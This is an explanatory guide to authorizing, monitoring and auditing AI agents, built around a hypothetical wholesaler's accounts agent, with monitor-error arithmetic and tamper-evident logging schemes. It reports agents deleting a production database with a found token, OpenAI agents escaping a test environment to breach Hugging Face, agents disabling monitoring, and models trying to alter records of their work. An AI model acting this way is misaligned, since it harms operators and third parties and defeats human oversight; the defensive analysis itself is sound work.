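Many permitted actions can also add up to something that nobody would have permitted. If the agent has a standing grant to pay bills under $1,000, paying 200 false bills could cost the wholesaler almost $200,000 without breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues count limits on this kind of accumulation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. A daily cap at the bank is a fairly good limit for money, but the equivalent for an agent that makes 200 small corrections to customer files is less clear.

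Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window. Kasselman and colleagues require that confirmation to lead to a grant from the authorization server, even though clicking "allow" can feel like granting permission. Otherwise the payment system would have to rely on the harness's report that somebody had clicked. They admit that the protocol they suggest for such approvals fits poorly when an approval is needed mid-task.

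### Shared keys

Many companies skip all of this and give the agent an API key that never expires. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone who holds one can use it, and the key does not identify the holder. According to NIST, keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs.

If the clerk, the accounts agent and a nightly backup program all use one key, the accounting system records the same name for all three. When a supplier's bank account is changed, the wholesaler cannot tell from the system who changed it, and an honest clerk could not prove that the agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case with email. A mail server shows four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have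 lost an entry, or an employee may have sent the message, because people share the account.

A shared key also makes it harder to stop an agent. The wholesaler would have to replace the key everywhere, which would interrupt the clerk's work and the backups, so it may hesitate when it should act at once. If the agent has its own identity, the wholesaler can revoke its access without affecting anyone else.

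The same problem arises when an employee runs an agent on a work computer under the employee's login. This is quick to set up and popular with programmers. But the agent can do everything the employee can do, and other systems record its actions as the employee's.

### Two sets of drafts

Neither the IETF's work nor NIST's is a finished standard. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims, and the first version under that name dates from September 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, can change at any time and are not binding. Several of this draft's writers work for companies that sell identity software, so they have expertise but also a stake in what it recommends.

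Zhao and colleagues note that the September version keeps the rule about local confirmations but leaves out important things. The minimum that systems must record about each action includes what the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. A log could meet this minimum by recording a request to make a payment without the payee or the amount. The draft also leaves each company to write its own policy, so the wholesaler would still have to decide who may approve what.

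NIST's February 2026 paper is also marked "draft" and consists largely of questions to the public. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans a practice guide with worked examples. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the center has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. The next step would be a draft project description, so the guide itself may not appear for some time.

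Companies do not need to wait for it, since OAuth and short-lived tokens already exist. The greater obstacle for the wholesaler is that it can use only the limits that its bank and accounting software support. If the software offers only keys with full access, the wholesaler can route the agent's requests through its own program, which passes on only approved ones, or buy different software.

### Four levels of access

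The wholesaler cannot ask the clerk to approve everything the agent does. One simple scheme is to sort actions by how hard they are to undo.

| Level | Example for the accounts agent | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an invoice or a supplier's balance | A manager decides once which records the agent may read |
| Propose | Draft a payment that has no effect yet | None to draft it, but a person must accept it before it takes effect |
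| Change reversibly | Add a ledger entry that a later entry can correct | A standing grant with limits on size and number, and a person who checks samples afterwards |
| Change irreversibly | Send money, or delete the only copy of a file | A grant from a named person for that exact action, with a second person for large sums |

Read access is the lowest level, but it still carries risks. An agent that can read every file can read the passwords in them, as happened at PocketOS, and can copy customers' data to places it does not belong.

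People can also easily misjudge which changes are reversible. Correcting a bank account number does not bring back payments already sent, so the wholesaler should treat a change of bank details as irreversible unless it holds payments to the new account for a few days while somebody checks with the supplier. This delay moves the change down a level. Redesigning a system like this is often better than adding an approval, because it protects the company even if the approver is tired.

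The agent should not decide which level an action belongs to, because the limit would again depend on the agent following an instruction. The accounting system can store a list of operations and their levels, and treat any unlisted operation as irreversible.

### Backups, logs and monitoring

The accounts agent should have no access to backups, because a backup protects the ledger only from failures that cannot also damage the backup. A separate program can copy the ledger every night under its own credential, and it needs permission only to add new copies. A third party can delete old copies, or the storage system can block deletion until the copies reach a certain age.

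The activity log needs similar treatment, since the harness has to add entries but never has a good reason to change old ones. Monitoring settings are a little different because people sometimes have legitimate reasons to change them, such as to silence an alarm that goes off every hour. If changing those settings had required a security employee's credential in OpenAI's two October cases, an agent that misread its task would have had to ask a security employee first.

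Separate credentials give no protection if the agent can find them. They should be in a store that the agent's account cannot open, and the agent must not be able to change permissions, including its own. Someone at the wholesaler still needs the highest level of access and can make the same mistakes as the agent, though usually more slowly and with more chance to notice them.

### Which limit would have saved PocketOS

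Several limits might have saved PocketOS's production database, some more reliably than others. A token tied to a single project would have helped only if that project did not contain the production volume. Crane had created his token to manage web domains, which may well have belonged to the production project. A token that could change only domains would have blocked the deletion, but Railway does not seem to have offered one for ordinary use. An expiry date might have been enough, because the agent found the token in a file where it had been left after it was no longer needed. Backups under a separate credential would not have prevented the deletion, but they could have made the outage much shorter.

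The best single limit was probably the 48-hour delay that Railway afterwards added to every deletion sent by software. It would have worked whichever token the agent found and whatever Crane had overlooked when he created it. The delay makes a deletion reversible but does not forbid it, so the rental firms might still have lost their bookings until someone cancelled the command. A token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the command itself.

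### Finding excess access automatically

A company with hundreds of agents would like software to find the ones with too much access. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each configuration lists an agent's task or role and its capabilities, and a method has to flag the capabilities that the task does not need.

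They score the methods by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged capabilities that really are excess) and recall R (the share of excess capabilities that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A method that flags everything has perfect recall and scores 0.601. Five rules that look for telltale words in the configuration together scored 0.654, with a recall of 0.910. Precision, calculated from these figures, rose from about 43 to 51 percent. The rules miss about one excess capability in eleven, and roughly half of their warnings are false. A language model acting as judge did somewhat better, scoring 0.695 against 0.648 for the rules on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed.

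The rules clearly beat flagging everything on four sources and did slightly worse on the other two. On one of the four, the capability that the task needed was always listed first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 excess capabilities without error. High scores on that source are therefore weak evidence of skill. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data.

The labels marking capabilities as excess are also uncertain. For three sources, other language models assigned them. For another, a capability was labelled excess if the agent had not used it in one recorded run. By that standard, the accounts agent's ability to record credit notes would be excess if no supplier sent one during that run.

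A scanner of this quality can give a person a list to start from, but it cannot show that an agent's access is right. If a single agent has twenty permissions, the head of accounts could read through them in a few minutes, with more information about the job than the scanner has. It is also easier to justify each permission when granting it than to discover later which ones nobody needs.

Tests of defenses against attacks usually measure how often attacks succeed and whether the agent still does its work. A defense could do well on both measures and still leave the agent able to delete the ledger if none of the test attacks tried to delete it. *Ajar* (2026) also measures how much privilege a defense leaves open, which is closer to what the wholesaler would want to know.

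### Approvals that people still read

The complaint that approvals slow work down and that people soon stop reading them is largely right when each action needs its own approval. If an agent handles 60 invoices a day and asks four questions about each, the clerk has to answer 240 questions, which takes two hours at 30 seconds each. The clerk will read the later questions less carefully than the first ones. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send a victim one login request after another until the victim accepts one to make them stop.

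People can approve a defined batch instead. On Tuesday morning the clerk might see a list of 55 payments totaling $312,000, all for ordinary amounts to known suppliers at unchanged account numbers. One approval produces one grant, which covers exactly those payments and expires at five o'clock, so the agent cannot add a payment or change an amount. The other five invoices, perhaps from new suppliers or for unusually large sums, go to the clerk separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* defends batch approval by arguing that an auditor can still check each action against the grant. Some providers are developing what NIST describes as "flight plans", a similar idea in which a person approves a set of actions before the agent starts.

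With batches, one careless click releases 55 payments. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by capping the total and by having the accounting system, rather than the agent, decide which payments count as ordinary. The list should show the payees and amounts that the payment system will enforce. If the clerk reads only the agent's summary, the agent could describe one set of payments and get approval for another.

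Listing an agent's commands in advance works well for repetitive jobs like paying invoices, but a programming agent looking for the cause of a fault cannot do this. Its operator could let it work freely on a copy of the system that holds no real customer data, and require one approval before the finished change goes to the live system. The approver would then examine a single result, though it may be long.

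The wholesaler can also test whether its approval process catches wrong payments. Once or twice a month, it could add a payment to the clerk's list with the wrong account number, using an account the wholesaler owns, and see whether the clerk rejects it. If the clerk approves most of these payments, the clerk needs shorter lists or more time. Until the clerk has them, the wholesaler should lower the bank's daily cap to a sum it can afford to lose.

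## Watching agents while they work

Suppose the wholesaler still lets its accounts agent edit bank details. At 10:00 the agent changes the packaging supplier's account number, and at 10:05 it submits the $8,400 payment. The harness writes both steps to the activity log. A program that reads the log in real time could hold the payment and prompt the clerk to ring the supplier, whereas an auditor who reads it in January can only work out where the money went.

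Logging means keeping a record of what the agent does. Monitoring means examining the agent's actions soon enough to step in, and auditing means checking afterwards what happened and whether it followed the rules. Monitoring and auditing are easy to confuse because the same software can do both. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, and notes that a scanner can run while the agent works or later. Running a scanner counts as monitoring only if somebody can act on the result in time, so a company can log everything an agent does without monitoring it.

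How soon an agent's action needs to be checked depends on the action. A clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry the same evening, but a bank transfer needs a check before the money leaves. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so only a check before the command ran could have stopped it. Checking in advance slows the agent down, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are hard to undo.

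### What a monitor should see

A monitor should see every tool call with its arguments, the details that determine what the call does. "Update supplier record" could mean a corrected postcode or a new bank account. In one benchmark of agents doing office work, the logs identified buttons only by number, so a monitor could not tell whether an agent had clicked "save" or "delete".

Monitoring should also cover any change to permissions, such as a new credential or user account, and to logs, alerts or the monitor itself. An agent that enters invoices has no reason to make such changes, so a person should review every one it makes. A programming agent may have a legitimate reason, so the monitor needs a description of the task the agent was given.

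The monitor should see how the agent's actions changed the system. For payments, a direct feed from the bank can show this without relying on the harness.

The monitor also has to take earlier steps into account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that each of an agent's steps can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying a supplier are both routine, but paying a supplier five minutes after changing its bank details is a warning sign. A monitor that judges each action separately would miss it.

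### Who owns the monitor

The people who run an agent usually want it to keep working. For example, a head of accounts who has promised to clear every invoice by five o'clock is not the best person to judge an alert just before that deadline. The monitor should belong to people whose work does not depend on the agent's output, such as a security team. A small company without one could use its outside accountant or IT contractor.

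Anyone, including the clerk, should be able to stop the agent, because a needless stop delays the wholesaler by only a few hours. Switching off the monitor should be much harder. Neither the agent nor its harness should have credentials that can switch it off, and the person running the agent should need the monitor owner's agreement to do so. The monitor should also turn back on automatically after a set time, in case people forget to restart it.

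A missing monitor raises no alerts, so its owner has to look for gaps. OpenAI found such gaps when its agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The owner could compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones every day, and occasionally run a harmless test action that should trigger an alert. NIST and two other US agencies included similar advice in voluntary practices published in October. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies urge operators to test and attack their own controls before deploying them, and to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway.

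In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model did things they had not wanted, and OpenAI withdrew it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

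Letting the user review alerts about an agent is quick, and the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished and may not recognize a security problem. If the agent changes company records, perhaps the user should be able to dismiss minor alerts while a second person decides on serious ones.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only low-severity misbehavior. It gives no figures, and the model did not always repeat its original behavior when replayed. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

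### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, and five of them are harmful. The company has a monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. That sounds accurate. On an average day, it catches 4.5 harmful actions and flags about 500 of the 49,995 harmless ones:

(5 × 0.90) + (49,995 × 0.01) ≈ 504 alerts

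Fewer than five of the day's 504 alerts, or about 0.9 percent, are real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need 42 hours to check them all. Reviewers would start to skim and might dismiss the real alerts along with the rest.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes this. A monitor that caught all five would still raise 505 alerts a day. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the total to about 54, and cutting it to 0.01 percent reduces it to between nine and ten, almost half of them real. However, lowering the false alarm rate usually makes a monitor less sensitive, so it also misses more harmful actions.

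The company could instead monitor fewer actions. Suppose only 1,000 of the 50,000 actions could do serious harm, and all five harmful ones are among them. The same monitor would then raise about 14 alerts, nearly a third of them real. This works only if the company chooses the 1,000 well, since any harmful action outside them would go unchecked.

Software could also screen the alerts before people see them. If a second check kept 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, the 504 alerts would shrink to 29, including four real ones. AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. But nobody may notice when the software dismisses a real alert. People should therefore read a random sample of the dismissed alerts, even though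 nearly all of them will be false alarms.

A company knows only about the harmful agent actions it has found, so it cannot calculate from ordinary operations what fraction of all harmful actions its monitor catches. It can get a rough estimate by planting test actions, provided that these resemble real failures.

### Cheap rules first, then a model

Simple rules cost almost nothing to run but miss anything their writer did not foresee. Dubois and colleagues, for example, looked for cases where a model had refused a task by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". They found a few, but other refusals used none of these words. A language model can recognize many more phrasings, but using one to read every action of every agent is expensive.

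*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) combines rules with a language model. The rules check each action an agent is about to take, alone and together with earlier ones, and flag those that need a closer look. The language model then reads the flagged action alongside the task and the agent's recent history, and judges it benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones block the action and stop the agent. The paper calls this auditing, but it is monitoring in the sense used here because it happens before the action takes effect.

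The system was tested on 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Rules first, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Rules first, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

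The tuned system used 69 percent fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, and halved the false alarms, but it caught about 9 percentage points fewer of the unsafe runs. These results depended heavily on the tuning. The researchers showed the same language model examples of what the system had missed or wrongly flagged, then had it rewrite both the rules and its own instructions over five rounds. Rules written once and never revised might perform more like the middle row.

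Each revision had to improve a score that rewards catches and penalizes false alarms and cost:

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (C / C₀)

TPR is the share of unsafe runs caught, FPR is the share of safe runs wrongly flagged, and C / C₀ is the cost relative to the starting version. The score gives equal weight to a percentage point of catches and a percentage point of false alarms. In a company with 1,000 runs a day, of which one is unsafe, an extra point of catches finds one more unsafe run every hundred days, while an extra point of false alarms stops about ten harmless runs every day. That trade could still be worthwhile if the unsafe run would delete the ledger, but the company should set the weights itself.

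With the same error rates, the tuned system's alerts would be correct far less often at a company where unsafe runs are rare. More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so about 94 percent of its alerts were correct. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the system would raise about 59 false alarms per 1,000 runs, and only about 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. The false alarm rate may also be higher than the 5.9 percent used here, because it was 24.2 percent on a separate set of runs that Zhang and colleagues used to check the tuning.

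The catch rate also has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues counted a detection whenever the model's provider refused to process a record because of its harmful content. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on such refusals, and without them the catch rate could be as low as 55.6 percent. Stopping an agent when the monitor cannot read its record is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the provider's filter, which the operator does not control. One refusal went away when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a request for screenshots.

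The recorded agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, while the monitor was the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a current agent might be harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulations of several agents working together. In these, the system caught all 20 attacks, flagged none of the 20 harmless runs and used over 80 percent fewer tokens. The results are encouraging, but few actions in the harmless runs looked risky.

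They also assume that nobody can tamper with the record the monitor reads, so a company would have to keep that record where its agents cannot change it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during tests of the models' cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, gives the following dates.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
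|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw unauthorized activity by an agent, including internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the significance of this activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline, and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
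| July 8–13 | Agents got out of the test environment, and breached Hugging Face's live systems from July 11 | OpenAI did not know about the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | It told Hugging Face and began containing the damage |
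| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part | |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI made the connection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not warn the researchers running the evaluation. That is fair for July 8 to 13, but the monitoring did produce warnings in the weeks before. On June 27, staff traced the alert to the right evaluation and then let it continue, and OpenAI has not explained why. People who deal with hundreds of false alarms may well become too ready to explain away a real one, and strange behavior is less alarming in a test of hacking skills than in an accounts department.

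On July 5, the responders repaired the service they could see was broken. If they had also had the May observation, they might have asked what else the agents were doing. The wholesaler could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if the clerk noticed an odd payment in March, the IT contractor noticed an odd login in April, and neither told the other.

In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". California makes a similar allegation about missed signs in its suit against the company. The account of May and June comes only from OpenAI because, as Forlini reports, it asked the outside investigators, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13.

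Before the incident, OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in what it calls a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. This monitoring did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack. So the agents with the most dangerous skills, running with some safeguards deliberately switched off, had less monitoring than agents doing everyday programming. A company with limited money for monitoring should spend it first on the agents that could do the most damage, which are not always the most widely used.

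According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it probably overstates how well the system would have done, because OpenAI had studied the incident and then improved the system's ability to recognize this kind of behavior. OpenAI also did not report how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same weeks.

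OpenAI reports that it has observed its models trying to alter records of their own work, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors read.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its most capable models, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors feed a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour.

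OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. On June 27, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation, but the new rule would have made pausing the default if the alert had received the highest rating. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it plans to specify who can pause work, who must be told, and who can approve a restart.

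The rule will cost a lot if severe alerts are often false, because each one that staff cannot resolve stops an expensive experiment. Staff may then feel pressure to call doubtful alerts false. The rule also depends on how alerts are rated. Neither of the October cases received the highest rating, so neither triggered an immediate page.

A similar rule would do little harm at a company like the wholesaler, because most invoices allow weeks for payment and the accounts agent could be paused for an afternoon. But half an hour to notify someone and another half hour to decide is far too slow to stop a bank transfer. The wholesaler would still need the bank or the accounting system to hold unusual payments before they go out.

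### Relying on a model's written reasoning

Much of OpenAI's plan depends on reading what a model writes as it works through a task. This can give earlier warning than watching its actions, because a model may write that it intends to get around a limit before it tries. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident often wrote openly about such intentions in their reasoning.

Newer models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior. Astra is also among the models subject to OpenAI's strictest monitoring requirement, so this method may be getting less effective where the company needs it most. Training could make this worse, because a model penalized whenever its reasoning mentions cheating might learn to stop mentioning it and still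 cheat.

Reasoning can also be misleading without any change in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may record false reasoning to conceal its purpose. Many operators cannot read a model's reasoning at all, since access depends on the model and how it is set up.

A monitor should therefore take suspicious reasoning seriously but give innocent reasoning little weight. If the accounts agent writes that it plans to skip the telephone check, the wholesaler should stop it before it pays anyone. If the agent writes that the new bank account is surely fine, the payment should still wait for the clerk, as it would if the agent had written nothing.

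### Employees' and customers' privacy

An agent's log contains a lot of information about people. The accounts agent's log might hold the clerk's instructions, emails from suppliers, and the time the clerk approved each payment. The agent in OpenAI's first October case was working with employees' feedback from Slack, and a monitor that read everything the agent read would have seen that feedback too.

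The clerk's manager could use the log to measure how fast the clerk works. This would be unfair to a clerk who is slow because she reads each payment carefully. It could also make the monitoring less effective, because employees who think the company is using the agent to watch them may start using a private agent that nobody monitors. The wholesaler should tell its staff what the log contains and let the monitor's owner use the log only to investigate the agent. Customers and suppliers have even less say than staff, because they may not know that an agent handles their files.

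Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out sensitive and personal information when preparing logs for analysis. This works well for research into general patterns but is harder for a monitor, because a self-employed supplier's bank account number is personal information and also the detail most likely to expose a fraud. The wholesaler could replace each account number with a code that stays the same wherever the number appears. The monitor would then detect that the supplier's code changed at 10:00 and that a payment followed at 10:05, without access to either number. If it raised an alert, the monitor's owner could look up the real numbers, and the system would record who did so.

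The rules-first design also somewhat reduces the personal data that the language model receives, because the model examines only the actions the rules select. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it examined an average of 2.3 actions per run, compared with 8.2 when it examined everything. The reduction in personal data is smaller than these figures suggest, because the model receives the agent's recent history with each action, including the full text of its messages. If an outside provider runs the monitoring model, that company receives all of this data too.

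Deleting logs quickly protects people's privacy, but the wholesaler may need them if a supplier disputes a payment a year later. The wholesaler could keep the payee, amount, time and approval for each payment for as long as it keeps its accounts, and delete the clerk's conversations with the agent after a few months unless somebody has raised a question about them.

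## What a log can and cannot prove

A payment record that the wholesaler keeps for several years will help settle a dispute only if the supplier has reason to believe that nobody has altered it. Cryptography can show with little effort that a log has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the harness recorded everything the agent did or that the entries were true. A buyer who reads "tamper-proof log" in a sales brochure could easily take it to mean that the log is unaltered, complete and true.

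### Append-only storage and signatures

Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. It stops the accounts agent from rewriting yesterday's log, as long as the agent cannot change the storage settings. An administrator usually can, and an auditor reading the log a year later may be unable to tell whether one did. Nian and colleagues therefore rank append-only storage above no protection but below hash-chained and signed logs.

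The harness can also sign each entry. A digital signature is a number computed from the entry and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody later changes $8,400 to $84,000, the signature no longer matches the entry. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but the text may still be false, because the harness can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Signing entries individually also doesn't reveal deletions, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid.

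### A chain of four entries

A hash chain ties the entries together. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The fingerprint of each entry is computed from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

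Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)

Here Xₙ is the new entry, Cₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function.

A toy rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the new payment amount, and keeps the last four digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. For the second entry below, 3 × 8,400 + 7,250 = 32,450, which gives 2450. The last column shows the fingerprints after someone changes the second payment from $7,250 to $1,250, perhaps to hide an overpayment of $6,000.

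| Entry | Payment | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,400 | 8400 | 8400 |
| 2 | $7,250, edited to $1,250 | 2450 | 6450 |
| 3 | $640 | 7990 | 9990 |
| 4 | $3,115 | 7085 | 3085 |

If the editor changes only the amount, a checker who recomputes the chain gets a fingerprint of 6450 for the second entry, but the log has 2450. If the editor replaces that fingerprint too, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the checker gets 9990 and the log has 7990, and each further repair moves it down another entry.

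The toy rule is much too weak for real use. The editor could leave the later fingerprints alone and change the third payment to $8,640, which brings the chain back to 7990. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, where nobody can feasibly find such a compensating change.

### Who holds the last fingerprint

An editor who replaces all three later fingerprints ends up with the chain 8400, 6450, 9990 and 3085, which passes every check. The editor can do this without a secret, using only the rule and permission to write to the log. The party that runs the logging software has both. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log of what agents asked to do and whether the system allowed it, states that someone with enough access to rewrite the whole table can escape detection unless a copy of the latest fingerprint exists elsewhere.

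Such a copy, held by another party, is a checkpoint. The wholesaler could email the last fingerprint to its outside accountant every evening. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 64 characters long, and the accountant cannot read the payments from it. An accountant who holds 7085 will reject a chain in which the fourth fingerprint is 3085. The accountant cannot tell from the mismatch which entry changed, but an older checkpoint narrows it down. If the accountant also received 8400 after the first entry, and it still matches, the change must come later.

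A checkpoint also reveals whether a log has been shortened. If someone deletes the last of four entries, the remaining three still form a valid chain, so only someone who knows the fourth existed would notice.

Log entries are exposed to tampering until the next checkpoint or copy leaves the machine. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) note in *HARDLOG* that audit systems commonly move entries to protected storage in batches, perhaps tens of seconds after the event, because moving each one immediately slows the machine too much. An attacker can alter the entries during that delay, and the whole deletion at PocketOS could have happened within it.

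Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offer some protection for a machine that cannot immediately send every log entry elsewhere. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. It authenticates each entry with the current key, runs that key through a one-way function to get the next one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over on Wednesday finds only Wednesday's key and cannot work out Tuesday's from it, so any forged entry for Tuesday will fail the check. The trusted machine can compute every key from the first one and verify the whole log.

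The intruder can still delete Tuesday's entries, although the trusted machine will detect the loss. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that writes only once, such as certain discs or a paper printout. No method can protect entries written after the takeover either, because the machine then logs whatever the intruder wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey repeated this caveat years later, saying that such logs work only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written."

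This scheme suits an accounts agent that works properly until a fraudulent email misleads it. It does not help if the harness has left events out of the log from the start, or if an operator kept a copy of the first key.

### Merkle trees

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the party keeping the log is its only author and that nobody trusts that party. After each entry, the party publishes a signed fingerprint of the entire log so far. Outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, collect these fingerprints.

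A dishonest log keeper could maintain two versions of the log and show one to the accountant and the other to the bank. Each version would be a perfect chain, so the accountant and the bank have to compare what they received. They also have to keep checking, because a log keeper that knows nobody will ever check a particular fingerprint can change the entries behind it. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log left unchecked in this way is not tamper-evident, whatever mathematics it uses. Random checks can be enough. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of checking each fingerprint, a log keeper that tampers on 50 occasions has about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping every check.

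Frequent checks take a lot of work with a hash chain, because the checker needs every entry between two checkpoints. A Merkle tree avoids this. It starts with a fingerprint of each entry, combines them in pairs to make new fingerprints, and repeats this until one is left, called the root. With four entries, the wholesaler can prove that the third is in the log by giving the accountant that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the joint fingerprint of the first two. The accountant combines them and compares the result with the root received earlier. Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a given event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains last month's log unchanged.

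An auditor can also use the tree to check that the results of some searches are complete. If each branch records the largest payment beneath it, and the same fingerprints protect that figure, the auditor can request every logged payment above $5,000 and check that none is missing. The auditor can skip any branch whose largest payment is $5,000 or less.

Speed is rarely a good reason for an operator to go without a hash chain, though there may be others. The 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

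### A perfect chain with a missing payment

If the accounts agent makes a fifth payment that its harness never logs, the chain and the accountant's checkpoint both still end in 7085, and every signature is valid. The cryptographic checks detect nothing because nobody changed or removed an entry.

A log has integrity if nobody has altered it since its entries were written, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Even specialists use "integrity" loosely. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* describes it as being about whether information is "accurate, unaltered, and consistent". Of these three properties, a hash chain with outside checkpoints can establish only that the information is unaltered.

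A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal of its log, which protects only the events that reach it. Events can also go missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a log remains complete under real load, since an overloaded system might drop entries from an otherwise immutable log.

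Numbering a log's entries can expose some omissions as gaps, but only if the agent's own software does not assign the numbers. That software could omit a payment and give its number to the next one. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing separate witness programs at points such as the model call and the tool call to number everything that passes. If entry 58 follows entry 56, something is missing. Witnesses only number traffic that goes through them, so an agent that found another route to the bank would leave no gap.

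To detect the fifth payment, the wholesaler needs an independent record, such as a bank statement, written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness can change. The accounting system's change history can serve this purpose for the ledger, and the authorization server's log can do so for grants. Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. The accounting system's history is independent of the agent but not of the wholesaler, whose administrator may be able to edit it, so a supplier who suspects the wholesaler would do better to ask for the bank's record.

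### Four things a claim has to name

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains how to make a claim such as "a person approves every external email" checkable. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four, so it can't be audited, whatever the logs contain.

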